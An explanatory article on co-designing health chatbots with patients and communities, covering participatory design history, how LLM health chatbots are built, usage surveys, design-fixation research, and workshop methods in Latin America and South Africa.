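# Co-designing health chatbots with communities: how workshops shape what a chatbot should do

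## What is co-design, and what is a health chatbot?

In co-design, the people who would use a health chatbot or be affected by it help work out what it should do. They may include patients, the relatives who care for them, residents, nurses and receptionists. A chatbot, or conversational agent, is software that people talk to in text or speech. Most co-design work happens in workshops, where a facilitator leads a small group through a few hours of discussion, stories and sketches. Some facilitators don't introduce the technology at first and ask only how people discuss health, and with whom. The idea of involving users in design is several decades older than the language models that now run most new health chatbots.

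### From trade unions to hospital wards

Participatory design took shape in Scandinavian workplaces in the 1970s. Employers were bringing in computers, and trade unions wanted their members to have a say over systems that would change their jobs. In one of the first projects, researchers worked directly with local clubs of the Norwegian Iron and Metal Workers Union, rather than studying the workers from outside, as earlier researchers would have. The workers had as much right to benefit from the project as the researchers did.

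This reflected the Scandinavian researchers' view that some conflicts between workers and employers were real and would not go away. They concluded that workers needed their own resources to take part in design at all. Many management thinkers of the time instead saw the firm as basically harmonious and believed better communication would resolve any quarrel.

In the 1980s, the Utopia project added hands-on methods. Participants tried out possible future tools, because it is hard to judge a system from a written description. At about the same time, the Florence project brought the approach to hospitals, working with nurses, a mostly female workforce, on ways to give them a say in how their work and its computer systems developed. Many Scandinavian health projects followed.

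The approach changed as it spread. North American designers tended to invite managers and executives along with workers, and to ask about single features, whereas the Scandinavians had asked about the whole system and the work around it. Health services later took up a version in which patients, staff and designers make things together before anyone has settled on a solution. People usually mean this version when they say "co-design".

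Writers use "co-design" and related terms loosely, and projects with the same label can differ widely, but these definitions are workable. Participatory design is the general approach, in which the people a system will affect help design it. In co-design, designers and people without design training work together on the design. Community-based co-design does this with a particular community, in its own setting and by its own norms.

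Participants lost bargaining power when co-design moved from the factory to the clinic. The metalworkers had a union to bargain for them, but a clinic's patients may never have met one another, and a patient who dislikes the clinic's new chatbot has little to bargain with. The Scandinavian story is also only one history of co-design. Communities dug irrigation canals and built up knowledge of medicinal plants over thousands of years without an outside expert to invite them. The change that began in the 1970s was narrower, in that professionals who controlled the means of design started to let other people take part.

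### One clinic, three ways to design its chatbot

Suppose that a neighbourhood clinic wants a chatbot because its phone lines jam every morning.

The clinic could use user-centred design, in which designers study people and have them test the product. It hires a software firm and gives it a brief to cut the number of calls. The firm's designers listen to calls, interview twenty patients, build a prototype and watch people try it. When they notice that older patients overlook a button, they move it. The patients have helped improve the chatbot, but they never saw the brief.

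In co-design, patients, receptionists and nurses work with the designers before a prototype exists and help to make it. They sort the clinic's calls by type, write out what a good answer would sound like, and debate what should happen when the answer is bad news. They may well change the brief, for example by pointing out that perhaps half of the morning callers only want someone to explain a test result they received the night before. The clinic still pays for the chatbot, the firm still writes the code, and someone at one of them decides which suggestions to include.

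In community-led design, the community starts the project and keeps control of it. For example, members of a residents' association who have seen neighbours give up on the phone line might decide that they want a chatbot. They find the money, hire a developer, and control what the chatbot contains and whether it keeps running. They might instead choose a volunteer with a mobile phone, which may work better.

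Real projects fall between these cases because who starts, takes part in and leads a project can each vary by degrees. After a workshop, designers often go back to their office, group the notes, decide what the notes mean and choose the next activity. If no participants are there, much of the design happens without them, even if they were active in the workshop. Critics use the term "consultative participation" for the weak form of co-design, in which people give opinions but others make the decisions.

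### How a health chatbot produces an answer

Older health chatbots mostly followed scripts in which a designer had written every question and reply in advance. Most new ones use a large language model (LLM), which a company has trained on large amounts of text. The model generates a reply one fragment at a time, and each fragment is a likely continuation of all the text so far. This lets an LLM respond in many languages to questions that no designer foresaw, but it also means that a false statement can be as fluent as a true one.

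A health service would rarely want to offer an LLM on its own. Suppose a patient messages her clinic's chatbot one evening because she forgot her blood pressure tablet that morning and wonders whether to take two now. Typically, a safety rule first checks the message for signs of an emergency, such as chest pain. If it finds any, the patient gets a fixed reply with the emergency number, and the LLM generates nothing. In this case it finds none, so a search program looks through documents the clinic has chosen, perhaps its leaflets, opening hours and a list of pharmacies, and picks out the passages closest in meaning to her question. The LLM then uses those passages to answer her, a method called retrieval-augmented generation.

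The software now combines the clinic's standing instructions, the fetched passages, the conversation so far and the new message into one long text. The instructions, which the patient does not see, may set the tone or forbid any advice to change a dose. Designers call them a persona prompt if they make the LLM speak as a particular character. The LLM generates a reply from the combined text, and a second filter may check the reply before it appears on the patient's phone. Products differ in the details, and some cautious behaviour comes from the model's training and needs no filter.

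Commercial products retrieve text from published medical research and from users' own records. ABC News' *Apple launches an AI health chatbot as part of a research study* (2026) describes Apple's study app, which Apple promises will answer only from trusted medical research and link to the peer-reviewed sources. The app gets the research through OpenEvidence, an AI tool for doctors, and Apple's own software puts it into plain language. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a feature that lets the company's chatbot, ChatGPT, draw on a person's medical records and Apple Health data. By default, the person must give permission first.

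A workshop can influence some of these parts far more than others. Participants mostly can't change the LLM, because its developer has trained it at great expense and has its own testers. OpenAI, for example, works with hundreds of physicians, who write realistic scenarios and detailed guides for scoring the answers. A community group might compare how well two models handle local speech and prefer one, but it could hardly do more than that.

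The chatbot's documents and instructions are ordinary text, which a developer can change in an afternoon. Residents may know what to add or correct. For example, they may know that the last bus to the hospital leaves at six, that their neighbours call diabetes "sugar", or that the diet leaflet lists foods no local shop sells. Responsibility for the safety rules has to be shared. Clinicians and the law set a minimum that no workshop should override, but participants can tell designers how a refusal sounds to someone who is frightened.

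There is some evidence that the parts of a chatbot within a workshop's reach matter. In an Oxford experiment cited by ABC News and published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026, chatbots identified the medical condition nearly 95% of the time when researchers tested them on clinical cases, but everyday users reached the right answer less than 35% of the time. Newer models have since come out, so the exact gap is probably out of date. Still, most of the loss occurred in the interaction between the chatbot and the person, which patients know something about. The experiment did not test whether a workshop can narrow the gap.

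### What people already use

Many people already use AI chatbots for health without waiting for a clinic to build one. In June 2026, 51% of US adults used an AI chatbot for some purpose (Pew Research Center, 2026). *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports from the same survey of 3,488 adults that 34% used one for at least one of eight health reasons. The most common reason was speed, which 28% of all adults gave. A quarter wanted to find out what was causing their symptoms, 22% mentioned the low cost, and 18% had questions they were uncomfortable talking about. Of those who used chatbots for health, 47% found the information extremely or very helpful and another 48% found it somewhat helpful. However, people can find an answer helpful without being able to tell whether it is right.

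Use varies by income, education and age. Kikuchi and colleagues put it at 48% among upper-income adults and 28% among lower-income adults, and at 44% among college graduates and 23% among people with a high school education or less. Among those aged 65 and over, it was 17%. The age gap may be closing, because NORC's *One Year Later, Use of AI for Health Information Jumps* reports the biggest increases among adults aged 45 and older and first-time users. For now, a company that improves its chatbot by watching its users will learn more from wealthier and more educated people than from others, which is one practical reason to go out and hold a workshop.

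Comparable surveys for other countries are harder to find. OpenAI said in July 2026 that more than 300 million people ask ChatGPT health questions each week. The figure in January was 230 million, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health*. Both figures are OpenAI's own counts and depend heavily on what it classes as a health question.

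Dedicated health chatbots from the large technology companies are very new. *Big Tech and the Rise of Consumer-Facing Health AI Assistants* (Athni, 2026) compared five of them in April 2026, and IAPP's *The health AI agent rush* gives most of their launch dates.

| Product | Launch | What it offers | Link to a clinician |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verily Me | Late 2025 | Health tracking, photo log of meals | Licensed providers review records and send recommendations |
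| ChatGPT Health | 7 January 2026; open to US adults from 23 July | Answers that draw on the user's records | Help with preparing for appointments |
| Claude for Healthcare | 11 January 2026 | Summaries and trends from the user's records | Help with preparing questions for a visit |
| Amazon's Health AI | 22 January 2026 | Explanations of results, medication renewals | Appointments and messages with One Medical, Amazon's clinic chain |
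| Copilot Health | 12 March 2026 | Cited sources, answer cards by experts | Directory by location, insurance and language |

Perplexity Health followed on 19 March, and Apple's study app on 15 November.

### The decisions at stake

These products can run on similar models and still differ a great deal, because someone has to decide each chatbot's purpose, users, language, channel and limits, and when it should hand over to a person. The neighbourhood clinic has to make the same decisions.

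A health chatbot's purpose determines most of the other design decisions. A chatbot that explains test results needs different documents from one that books appointments, and causes different harm when it fails. Designers also need to decide who counts as a user. For example, if a daughter manages her father's medication and writes on his behalf, they need to decide whether she is a user and whether she may see his results. Language includes the choice between English and Spanish, but also how formal the chatbot should be, which words people use for their own illnesses, and whether people who have difficulty reading can speak to it.

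The channel is where people use the chatbot, such as a website, a messaging app, a phone line or a screen in the waiting room. OpenAI misjudged the channel at first. It gave early testers a separate space for health inside ChatGPT, but found that over 70% of their health conversations happened outside it, for instance while they were planning meals. So the company made health records available, with permission, in any conversation. User-centred design worked here because the designers watched what people did and corrected the product. OpenAI could afford to build it twice, but a small clinic may not be able to.

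Limits concern what the chatbot must not do and what it may know. OpenAI executives stressed to Fierce Healthcare and other reporters that ChatGPT is not for diagnosis or treatment. Yet a quarter of US adults ask chatbots about the cause of their symptoms, which is very close to asking for a diagnosis, and a disclaimer probably does little to stop them. Kikuchi and colleagues found that 29% of people who use chatbots for health would be extremely or very comfortable sharing personal data with one, while 26% would be not too comfortable or not at all comfortable.

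The hand-over may be the hardest of these decisions. Amazon's assistant can pass a user to a One Medical clinician, while a general chatbot can only urge people to seek care. Fierce Healthcare reports that a Florida man sued OpenAI in July 2026, claiming that ChatGPT's advice had delayed his care for a pulmonary embolism, a potentially fatal blocked artery in the lung. He asked the court to halt ChatGPT Health until independent evaluators find it safe. Ashley Alexander, who runs health products at OpenAI, responded to a question about the case partly by citing test results. She said the company's latest models recommended emergency care more than 99% of the time when they should, and avoided needless referrals 99% of the time. Those tests measure whether the advice to go is correct. Planning a hand-over to a clinic also requires knowing who is on duty at nine in the evening, how a patient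 without a car would get there, and whether she would go if the advice came from a chatbot.

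## Why talk about health before anyone mentions a chatbot?

Suppose a neighbourhood clinic invites patients to a workshop and opens with the question "How could a chatbot help you?" Every idea the patients write down will describe a use for a chatbot. This is technology-first ideation, in which organisers present a technology and then ask for ideas. It is quick, and people often enjoy it, but the clinic can't learn from these ideas whether its patients needed a chatbot.

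*Towards culturally-appropriate conversational AI for health in the majority world* (Peters, Espinoza and colleagues, 2025) describes eight workshops with 108 Latin American participants in Peru, Argentina and the UK. The researchers came from technology disciplines and admitted that they were already interested in where a chatbot might be useful, but they wanted to keep open the possibility that digital technology would not be appropriate. So they first asked for stories about health conversations in general, and introduced the chatbot only in the second half of the day.

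Starting with health did not leave the question completely open, because the chatbot was on the programme whatever people said before lunch. The professionals' workshops in Córdoba and Lima also included AI specialists, so participants there could probably guess that the discussion would turn to AI. Still, participants had already described their problems in their own terms by the time they were introduced to the chatbot.

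### What can go wrong when the chatbot comes first

An example tends to narrow the ideas that follow it. If a facilitator demonstrates a chatbot that reminds people to take their tablets, the group will probably suggest reminders for appointments, repeat prescriptions and eye tests. Researchers call this tendency to reproduce features of an example "design fixation", and it can happen to imaginative people who aren't trying to please anyone.

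The wording of the question can do harm even if nobody fixates. "How could a chatbot help?" assumes that it could. A patient who thinks the clinic should hire a second receptionist can either keep quiet or sound negative, so her view is unlikely to be recorded. A manager who later counts forty uses for a chatbot and no objections may mistake that for demand. This problem is clear without an experiment, and the facilitator can easily fix it by asking a different question.

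Participants may also say what they think the researchers want to hear. Peters and colleagues paid people for their time and gave them lunch. They also acknowledged that their positions, mostly at privileged European institutions, might affect how participants saw the balance of power, so a local researcher helped to run each workshop. After a pleasant day with people who are keen on chatbots, participants may feel rude saying they would never use one. It is hard to say how strong this effect is in co-design.

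People may also recast their problems to fit the technology. A chatbot mostly supplies information, so a group that has to find a use for one will look for problems that information could solve. If a man skips his insulin because he can't afford it, the group might describe him as a patient who needs to understand why insulin matters.

Something like this may have happened in the Latin American workshops, even though they discussed health first. Lack of money was the most prominent obstacle to care in people's stories, followed by distance and by shortages of medicines, doctors and appointments. Yet many of the later chatbot ideas were about information. One professional in Córdoba saw a use for a chatbot during the long wait for a consultation, which might help but would not shorten the wait. People may still recast a problem after talking about health first, but the discussion leaves a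 record of the original problem, and a clinic can check the chatbot ideas against it.

### Experiments on copying

Of these worries, design fixation has the most experimental evidence. David Jansson and Steven Smith published the original experiments in 1991 and defined fixation as "blind adherence to a set of ideas or concepts". Their participants were senior mechanical engineering students and, in one experiment, professional engineers. Each worked alone on a design problem, such as a car-mounted bicycle rack, a measuring cup for blind people or a disposable coffee cup that would not spill. All of them received a written brief, and half also saw a picture of an existing solution.

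The two groups produced similar numbers of designs, but people who had seen the picture produced designs more like it. In a later experiment, their work was also less flexible and less original. *Exposure effects in design idea generation* credits Jansson and Smith with the first experimental demonstration of fixation, and notes that examples are supposed to stimulate more ideas.

Jansson and Smith put deliberate flaws in their examples, including features that contradicted the brief, because copying a good feature might be sensible. People copied the flaws too, some even after the researchers had told them to avoid those features. This is the most worrying result for anyone planning a workshop, because it suggests that people can't always ignore an example even when they try.

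*The Effects of Generative AI on Design Fixation and Divergent Thinking* (Wadinambiarachchi, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) tested whether generative AI, which can produce endless new examples, helps people avoid fixating on one they have already seen. Sixty people with some experience of visual design each had 20 minutes to sketch as many avatars as possible for a kind, caring and intelligent chatbot. Everyone first saw the same example, a cute robot with 14 distinctive features. Twenty people then worked without further help, twenty could search Google Images, and twenty could use Midjourney, a program that generates pictures from written descriptions.

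Two raters who did not know the aims of the experiment counted how many of the robot's features appeared in each sketch. The researchers also measured how many sketches each person made, how many different kinds, and how rare each kind was among the other participants.

Both tools increased copying from the example, by similar amounts. Converted from the researchers' statistical estimates, the figures show that a typical sketch shared about 3.3 of the 14 features with the example when people had no help, 4.6 with image search and 4.9 with Midjourney. The other results are less certain. The Midjourney group made somewhat fewer sketches, of fewer kinds, but the range of plausible effects includes zero for both measures. The loss of originality was negligible.

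The descriptions people typed into Midjourney help explain the copying. Of 117 descriptions, 52 reused words from the brief, and more than half mentioned a robot or a chatbot. Humanoid robots much like the example made up 44% of the resulting images, and many participants drew what they saw. One said he would copy an image and then "tweak it a little bit".

Some participants moved away from the robot but became fixated on something else. One typed "goddess" and drew three similar women's faces that closely resembled Midjourney's pictures. Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues call this fixation displacement. Their score would not detect it, because a woman's face has little in common with a robot and so counts as a departure from the example. Another participant avoided this, starting with dragons, moving on to a robot version of Einstein and finishing with an abstract design unlike anything in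 the brief.

The researchers ran the experiment in May 2023, and newer image generators may produce more varied pictures. But the participants chose the words, and they might still borrow them from the brief when using a better model. Every participant also saw the robot first, so we can't tell from the experiment how much that first example mattered. The results do suggest that showing a second example is an unreliable way to undo the influence of the first. If a group keeps proposing reminders and the facilitator shows it a symptom checker, the group may fixate on that instead.

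Teaching people about fixation may work better. Howard, Maier and colleagues (2013), in *Overcoming design fixation through education and creativity methods*, taught teams of master's students about fixation, gave them three of Jansson and Smith's problems, and found that the teaching reduced it. The study had only 12 teams, and other researchers have had mixed results with warnings. Still, if fixation were the only worry, a clinic could reasonably show its chatbot at the start and spend ten minutes explaining how examples affect people.

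### Asking what people want before offering a tool

*Human-AI Interaction for User Safety in Social Matching Apps* (Zytko, Furlo and Aljasim, 2021) describes workshops that were more like the ones on health. The researchers met online with groups of four to six people, all women or LGBTQIA+, to design dating apps that might help prevent sexual violence. Before introducing AI, they asked each person how someone should give consent to a sexual encounter, and the group discussed the answers. The researchers feared that participants would otherwise get caught up in designing "cool new technology" and forget what it was supposed to achieve.

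A question like this gives the group a standard for judging a chatbot. If people agree that consent should be spoken, an app that infers it from a few friendly messages fails that standard. The neighbourhood clinic could ask what a good phone call with the receptionist would be like, and later judge the chatbot by the answer.

Discussing outcomes did not guarantee original ideas. Early on, participants mostly suggested variations on existing dating apps. The researchers then asked them to imagine an app ten years in the future, and reported that the ideas became much more creative. Zytko and colleagues also found that tightly structured tasks helped people brainstorm, because they worried less about whether they were doing what the researchers expected. This weakly suggests that participants try to please researchers. The work was still in progress and had no comparison group, so it is best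 read as advice from experienced facilitators.

### From sketches to stories

People in the fixation experiments were sketching inventions, such as a robot, while people in a health workshop are mostly recalling experiences, such as a mother's diabetes. Seeing a chatbot demonstration first might still change which experiences they think are worth telling. A woman might describe the leaflet she couldn't understand but leave out the two buses she took to the clinic. That seems plausible, but the sketching experiments did not test it.

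Fixation may not affect everyone equally. Purcell, Williams and Gero, in *Fixation Effects*, repeated the original experiment with designers from several disciplines and added a second picture. Only designers from the original discipline clearly fixated, and only on the original picture. Perhaps people fixate on an example when it uses principles they already know from their own work. If so, patients with no technical training might be fairly safe from fixation. But everyone knows how to hold a conversation, so a chatbot may be an unusually easy example to fixate on.

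The form of the example probably also matters. *Idea fixation in design* points out that the early experiments relied mainly on pictures, whereas a workshop might use a spoken description or a working product. Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues review earlier research suggesting that rough or partial examples cause less fixation than finished ones. If so, a polished demonstration is more likely to cause fixation than a facilitator's two-sentence explanation.

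The biggest difference is the brief, which let participants in the avatar experiment draw a robot, a goddess or an abstract shape, but not decide that the chatbot needed no avatar. Fixation experiments measure how widely people explore a task that someone else has set. They support the claim that an early example can make a group's ideas more alike, but they have little bearing on whether a group would reject the chatbot altogether. The argument about the wording of the question is more useful for that.

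### The case for showing people what AI can do

People can't ask for what they don't know is possible. A grandmother who reads with difficulty is unlikely to request a service that understands voice messages in her own language and answers aloud if she has never heard of one. Keeping the technology from her also leaves the real designing to the designers, who know what they could build and will decide after she has gone home. The researchers in the Utopia project let workers try out possible future tools for much the same reason.

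Ideas that people come up with unaided are also often impossible to build. *Making the Right Thing* (Jung, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) puts the failure rate of AI projects at about 85% and links it to poor ideas at the start. Data scientists tend to think of services that customers don't want, while designers tend to think of ones that nobody can build. A workshop that collects such ideas wastes participants' time and may leave them disappointed.

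Even specialists struggle to think of useful tasks for AI models. Park, Forlizzi and Zimmerman (2025), in *Exploring the Innovation Opportunities for Pre-trained Models*, began by thinking up tasks for large language models and similar systems, such as giving feedback on posters and scanning CVs. Almost none of their prototypes worked well enough to be useful, so they switched to studying 85 applications that other researchers had already built. Models have improved greatly since then, and some of the failed ideas would probably work now. But even a better model can't book an appointment without access to the clinic's booking system, and patients can't know whether it has that access unless someone tells them.

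Yildirim and colleagues (2024), in *Sketching AI Concepts with Capabilities and Examples*, tried two ways of opening a workshop about AI in intensive care. Each two-hour workshop involved 15 to 17 people from the researchers' own team of 22, which was made up of ten people from health care, six data scientists and six specialists in design and human-computer interaction. The team had data from 39 intensive care units and wanted to find good uses for it.

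The first workshop started from clinicians' needs. The facilitators asked, for example, how the team might reduce the burden of documentation, and encouraged people to forget the limits of technology. The team judged most of the resulting ideas hard to build and only about half of them useful. Many required near-perfect AI. For example, a system to predict when a nurse and a doctor would disagree about an assessment would help only if it was right about nine times out of ten.

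Before the second workshop, the researchers chose a few AI capabilities, mostly ones that are useful even when the AI makes mistakes, and matched each with a familiar product. A spam filter, for instance, sorts things into two groups. They spent the first ten minutes on these examples and then asked where something similar might help in intensive care. A nurse practitioner suggested separating "sick" patients, who need close attention, from "busy" ones, who need many time-consuming procedures, so that a unit could divide the work better. Others suggested predicting which medicines a unit would need and ordering them early.

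The team judged these ideas more varied and easier to build, and many still looked valuable. Clinicians had also learned terms they could use to question the data scientists. They asked whether AI could "notice" a sequence of orders or "cluster" tasks, and the conversation turned to what was feasible and whether the data existed.

This is decent evidence that examples can make ideas more practical, but much weaker evidence about the best order. The second workshop involved many of the same people as the first, so they may have improved through practice. The researchers had developed the examples themselves and scored their own ideas. The design specialists thought the second workshop was a success, while their colleagues found it repetitive and the lead clinician wondered why they were starting from scratch. Yildirim and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out an effect of order,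 and they call for controlled studies.

This team also fixated on one format, imagining its new ideas as alerts although clinicians already receive too many of them. It tended to dismiss an idea because an alert would be a bad way to deliver it. In a third workshop, the researchers had to separate what the AI would predict from how staff would hear about it.

Both opening workshops were about AI from the start and didn't cover whether intensive care needed it. Some ideas from the first workshop required no AI, which the team counted as a weakness. But those might be the most valuable ideas for a clinic still deciding whether to pay for a chatbot.

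The two approaches therefore suit different decisions. A hospital that has the data, the money and a firm intention to build something with AI has good reason to start with what AI can do. A community that hasn't decided anything yet should start with its health, then learn what the technology can do before it chooses. Yildirim and colleagues did something similar when they took one idea to 11 nurses and respiratory therapists from outside the team, asking how they currently did the job before showing them sketches.

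Researchers could run a simple, direct test of the order by randomly assigning similar groups to see a chatbot before or after talking about their health. They could then count the problems each group raised that information can't solve, and the number of groups that decided against a chatbot. None of the studies above made that comparison.

### When people arrive with a chatbot in their pocket

Waiting to mention the chatbot makes most sense if participants don't already have one in mind. In 2026 many do, even if the facilitator doesn't bring it up, since about half of US adults use AI chatbots and a third use them for health. Even in 2024, some of the Latin American participants judged the workshop's chatbot partly by their experience with other chatbots.

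This objection seriously weakens the argument from fixation. A woman who has asked ChatGPT about a rash already has an example of a health chatbot in mind, whatever order the workshop follows. The dating-app workshops had the same problem, since everyone already knew what a dating app looked like. A prompt that pushes people away from the familiar product, such as the one about ten years in the future, may help more than avoiding any mention of chatbots.

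The other arguments hold up better because they depend on what the organisers do. A daily user of ChatGPT can still say that her real problem is the bus fare, as long as someone asks about her problems rather than chatbots. She may still feel she should please the organisers, but she will find it harder to guess what they want if they have not started with a demonstration. She may even be franker because she has probably seen a chatbot get something wrong.

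Prior use also weakens the case for starting with what chatbots can do. Regular users already know that software can answer questions about symptoms. They may be familiar only with general chatbots, and not know that a clinic can connect one to its appointment book or restrict it to the clinic's own leaflets. They would need to hear about those options at some point, but not necessarily at the start.

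People also arrive with different levels of experience with chatbots. Older people, poorer people and those with less education are less likely to use them for health. If a mixed workshop opens with chatbots, the regular users become the experts and the others may defer to them. A retired cleaner who has spent years looking after her husband has as much to say as anyone if the workshop opens with health instead.

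Facilitators can start with health and still discuss chatbots when participants bring them up. When health professionals in Córdoba talked about health conversations, they described how patients look up their conditions on Google before an appointment, and nobody had to present a search engine to them first. If a participant says that she asked her sister about a lump, then ChatGPT, then the pharmacist, the facilitator can ask what she wanted from each of them and why she went on to the next.

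## How does a workshop draw out health conversations?

Some of the health conversations designers most need to hear about are ones people would rather not repeat to strangers, such as one in which a man hides a diagnosis from his wife. A workshop has to let people draw on these conversations without pressing anyone to reveal private details. Much of the planning for the Latin American workshops, including the length of lunch, served this purpose.

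### Eight workshops in five weeks

Peters, Espinoza and colleagues (2026), in *Towards culturally-appropriate AI for health in the majority world*, give the peer-reviewed account of the study. They held these workshops in May and June 2024:

| Date | Place | People | Who took part | Venue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 May | London (pilot) | 11 | Mixed | University |
| 20 May | Cardiff | 9 | Lay people | University |
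| 28 May | Córdoba, Argentina | 20 | Professionals | University |
| 30 May | Carlos Paz, Argentina | 21 | Lay people | Office |
| 10 June | Lima, Peru | 21 | Professionals | University |
| 12 June | Huancayo, Peru | 6 | Lay people | Hotel |
| 13 June | Huancayo, Peru | 6 | Professionals | Hotel |
| 20 June | Lima, Peru | 14 | Lay people | Field workers' office |

The workshops had 108 participants in total, but the researchers used the London workshop only to test the activities and left it out of their analysis. The findings therefore come from 97 people, including 50 lay people and 47 professionals.

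Lay people were residents who used local health services and had no special expertise in health or technology. Professionals included doctors, psychologists, AI specialists and community health workers. In Peru, community health workers are volunteers who go door to door in their own neighbourhoods. Peters and colleagues noted in the earlier version of the study that most of the professionals in Huancayo were medical students, so a remark from a "professional in Huancayo" may come from someone still in training.

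The researchers recruited participants through people they or their partners already knew. In Lima, community health workers from earlier studies invited residents of Villa El Salvador, a district on the city's southern outskirts with a history of community activism. Youth clubs and choirs spread the word in Carlos Paz, and the dean of the medical faculty helped in Córdoba. In Huancayo, community health workers invited their neighbours and also took part.

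An invitation from a health worker who has visited your home is easier to trust than a flyer from a foreign university, but it is less likely to reach people who avoid health workers. Participants had to be adults who spoke Spanish and considered themselves Latin American. The Spanish requirement excluded some people in Peru, which has 48 Indigenous languages.

Everyone received the national minimum hourly wage of the country they were in. This might replace a cleaner's lost pay for the day but would be a token amount for a doctor. Nobody who came to a workshop refused to participate or left early.

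### Keeping patients and doctors apart

Peters and colleagues separated lay people from professionals partly because the two groups know different things. They also worried about the difference in power between the groups. A patient may not want to talk about her health with experts listening, and a doctor may not want to speak frankly about patients with patients in the room.

In another project in Peru, carers and health workers sat at the same tables in workshops on feeding children under two. Ortega, Bartolini and colleagues (2024), in *Barriers and Facilitators to Participation when Involving Caregivers and Healthcare Workers*, report that health professionals dominated some discussions, even though the team made sure that carers were never outnumbered. When a facilitator asked a group a question, a professional sometimes answered for everyone, and the facilitator had to ask the carers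 again.

Even with health workers present, one carer said that nurses sometimes rushed them and that the treatment was not always good. A health worker acknowledged that staff sometimes treated mothers badly. This exchange could not have happened if the two groups had met separately, and it may have been more useful to the health centre than a complaint that staff read later.

So people don't always need to be separated to speak frankly, though separating them is probably still safer for a single day among strangers. Ortega and colleagues ran a series of workshops, which gave at least some participants time to get used to one another, and the workshops were about children's food. People might find it harder to criticise a doctor to his face about something more private.

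### Three hours of work and two of eating

Each Latin American workshop lasted five hours, including almost two for lunch and coffee. Peters and colleagues considered these breaks key to building trust between participants and researchers, though they did not test whether a shorter lunch would have worked as well. Lunch also gave the team time to prepare the chatbots for the afternoon.

Fernanda Espinoza, a Peruvian design engineer, led all eight workshops in Spanish. A community organiser helped in Villa El Salvador, and a participant also acted as a facilitator in Huancayo. The team allowed no other observers, so participants did not have to wonder who was watching them and taking notes.

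In the first half of the day, participants discussed their existing health system and their experiences of it. Most of the material about health conversations came from an activity in which they made up stories.

### Telling a story about someone else

In projective storytelling, people tell a story about characters in an ambiguous picture. The facilitators divided participants into groups and gave each group a worksheet with simple line drawings of people interacting. A photograph on the project's web page, Positive Computing's *CALMS*, shows a worksheet with two people talking and empty speech bubbles above them. Each group had to describe the health situation in the picture.

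Suppose the drawing shows an older and a younger woman. One group might decide they are a mother and daughter arguing about whether to see a doctor, while another might see a patient and a nurse. The participants have to decide who is ill, who knows about it and what each person says, using only what they know of such conversations. Each group then told its story to the whole room.

Telling a story in the third person protects the teller. A woman whose brother hid his HIV status can invent a character who does the same, without revealing where the idea came from. This also protects her brother, who never agreed to take part in a workshop. Because the characters were fictional, participants sent none of their own medical details to OpenAI, whose model ran the afternoon's chatbots.

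The protection has limits. The lay workshop in Huancayo had six people, recruited largely by word of mouth, and some of them may have recognised a neighbour's troubles in a story. A group can also press its members for details.

Storytelling also has a drawback, because the researchers can't tell whether a story really happened, combines several people's experiences or came from a television drama. The stories are good evidence of what participants find believable and worth worrying about, but not of how often anything happens. If three groups invent a patient who can't afford medicine, a designer should plan for that patient, but a health ministry would need a survey to find out how many such patients there are.

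### What the London pilot changed

The 11 people in London came from several countries, including Chile, Colombia and Honduras, and the facilitators asked them to think about health care back home. Their feedback led to changes that would be easy to overlook when planning on paper.

The most important change was probably removing the captions from the drawings on the worksheet. If a caption mentions a doctor, every story will have a doctor in it. Without a caption, a group can decide that the conversation takes place at a bus stop. The same worry about early examples led the researchers to hold back the chatbot.

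They also added illustrations for people who read with difficulty, and simplified one activity to focus on a problem. They brought spare tablets for the afternoon because not everyone could rely on their own phone. After asking colleagues in Peru and Argentina what mixed groups would understand, they replaced "chatbot" with "asistente virtual" (virtual assistant), though participants sometimes still said "chatbot".

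A London pilot was an imperfect test of the workshop because the team had recruited partly among university staff and through networks that included embassy workers. People recruited this way probably found worksheets more familiar than some residents of Huancayo did.

### Picture cards in South Africa

The drawings were adaptations of picture cards from an earlier project on the health of mothers and young children. *Community-based Co-design across Geographic Locations and Cultures* (Till, Farao and colleagues, 2022) describes that project's workshops with 43 mothers, fathers and community health workers. They were held in Soweto, the large township in Johannesburg; in Athlone, in Cape Town; and at two rural sites, Sweetwaters in KwaZulu-Natal and a group of villages in Limpopo.

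The researchers began with 58 interviews in the first half of 2021, asking what made it hard to get care. They identified ten challenges from these interviews and a review of earlier research, including misinformation, care after childbirth, the choice between traditional healers and Western medicine, and fathers' involvement. They drew a black-and-white card for each challenge. The cards had few words and showed people who looked like the participants, with both rural and urban buildings.

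In the workshop, a facilitator held up a card and asked what people saw. She then asked for an example from their own lives, read out the card's title in the local language and checked whether they agreed with it. The group ranked the cards and continued with the top two or three. A second set of cards showed people, places and technologies that might be part of a solution, and participants finished by building models from craft materials.

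Each of these cards had an intended meaning that the facilitator wanted the group to reach, because people can't rank problems until they agree what the problems are. This South African method is better for choosing among known problems, while the vague drawings on the Latin American worksheets, which had no right answer, are more likely to reveal a problem that nobody asked about in the interviews.

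People read their own meanings into the cards. Only two cards were about COVID-19, but participants in Limpopo connected most of the cards to it, perhaps because of community meetings about vaccines. The facilitator's wording also affected the answers. People listed details in the picture when asked "What do you see on this card?" but explained it and reflected when asked "What is happening on this card?" The Latin American facilitators used something close to the second question.

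Ranking the cards was surprisingly difficult. In Sweetwaters, a show of hands left many cards tied, and the group had to vote again. In Soweto, participants ranked the cards from one to ten with coloured stickers, but some cards got too few stickers. In Cape Town, people first ranked a small set of cards on their own and then voted almost identically. Till and colleagues suggest that thinking alone, without peer pressure, may explain the agreement, but all the mothers there had children with special needs, so they may have had the same priorities anyway.

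The technology cards also caused problems. The term "chatbot" was unfamiliar to many participants, and three of the four sites left chatbots out of their ideas. In Cape Town, the facilitator showed examples on her phone and compared them with government chatbots that people had used, and the groups made good use of them. This supports explaining the technology at some point, although it doesn't show when.

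### Who may speak, and about what

The facilitators spoke the local languages, but they also had to account for local customs. In the rural workshops, people observed *hlonipha*, a code of respect in Zulu, Sotho and other southern African cultures. It affects how women speak in front of men and how younger people behave towards elders, and it makes interrupting rude. Each person explained a card in turn while the others waited, so the sessions took much longer than the researchers had planned, with the one in Sweetwaters lasting six and a half hours.

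The card on care after childbirth was the hardest to discuss. In Sweetwaters, the facilitators assured the women that they could talk about anything, but the women discussed this topic fully only after the one father present gave his permission. In Limpopo, a father asked the facilitator to skip him.

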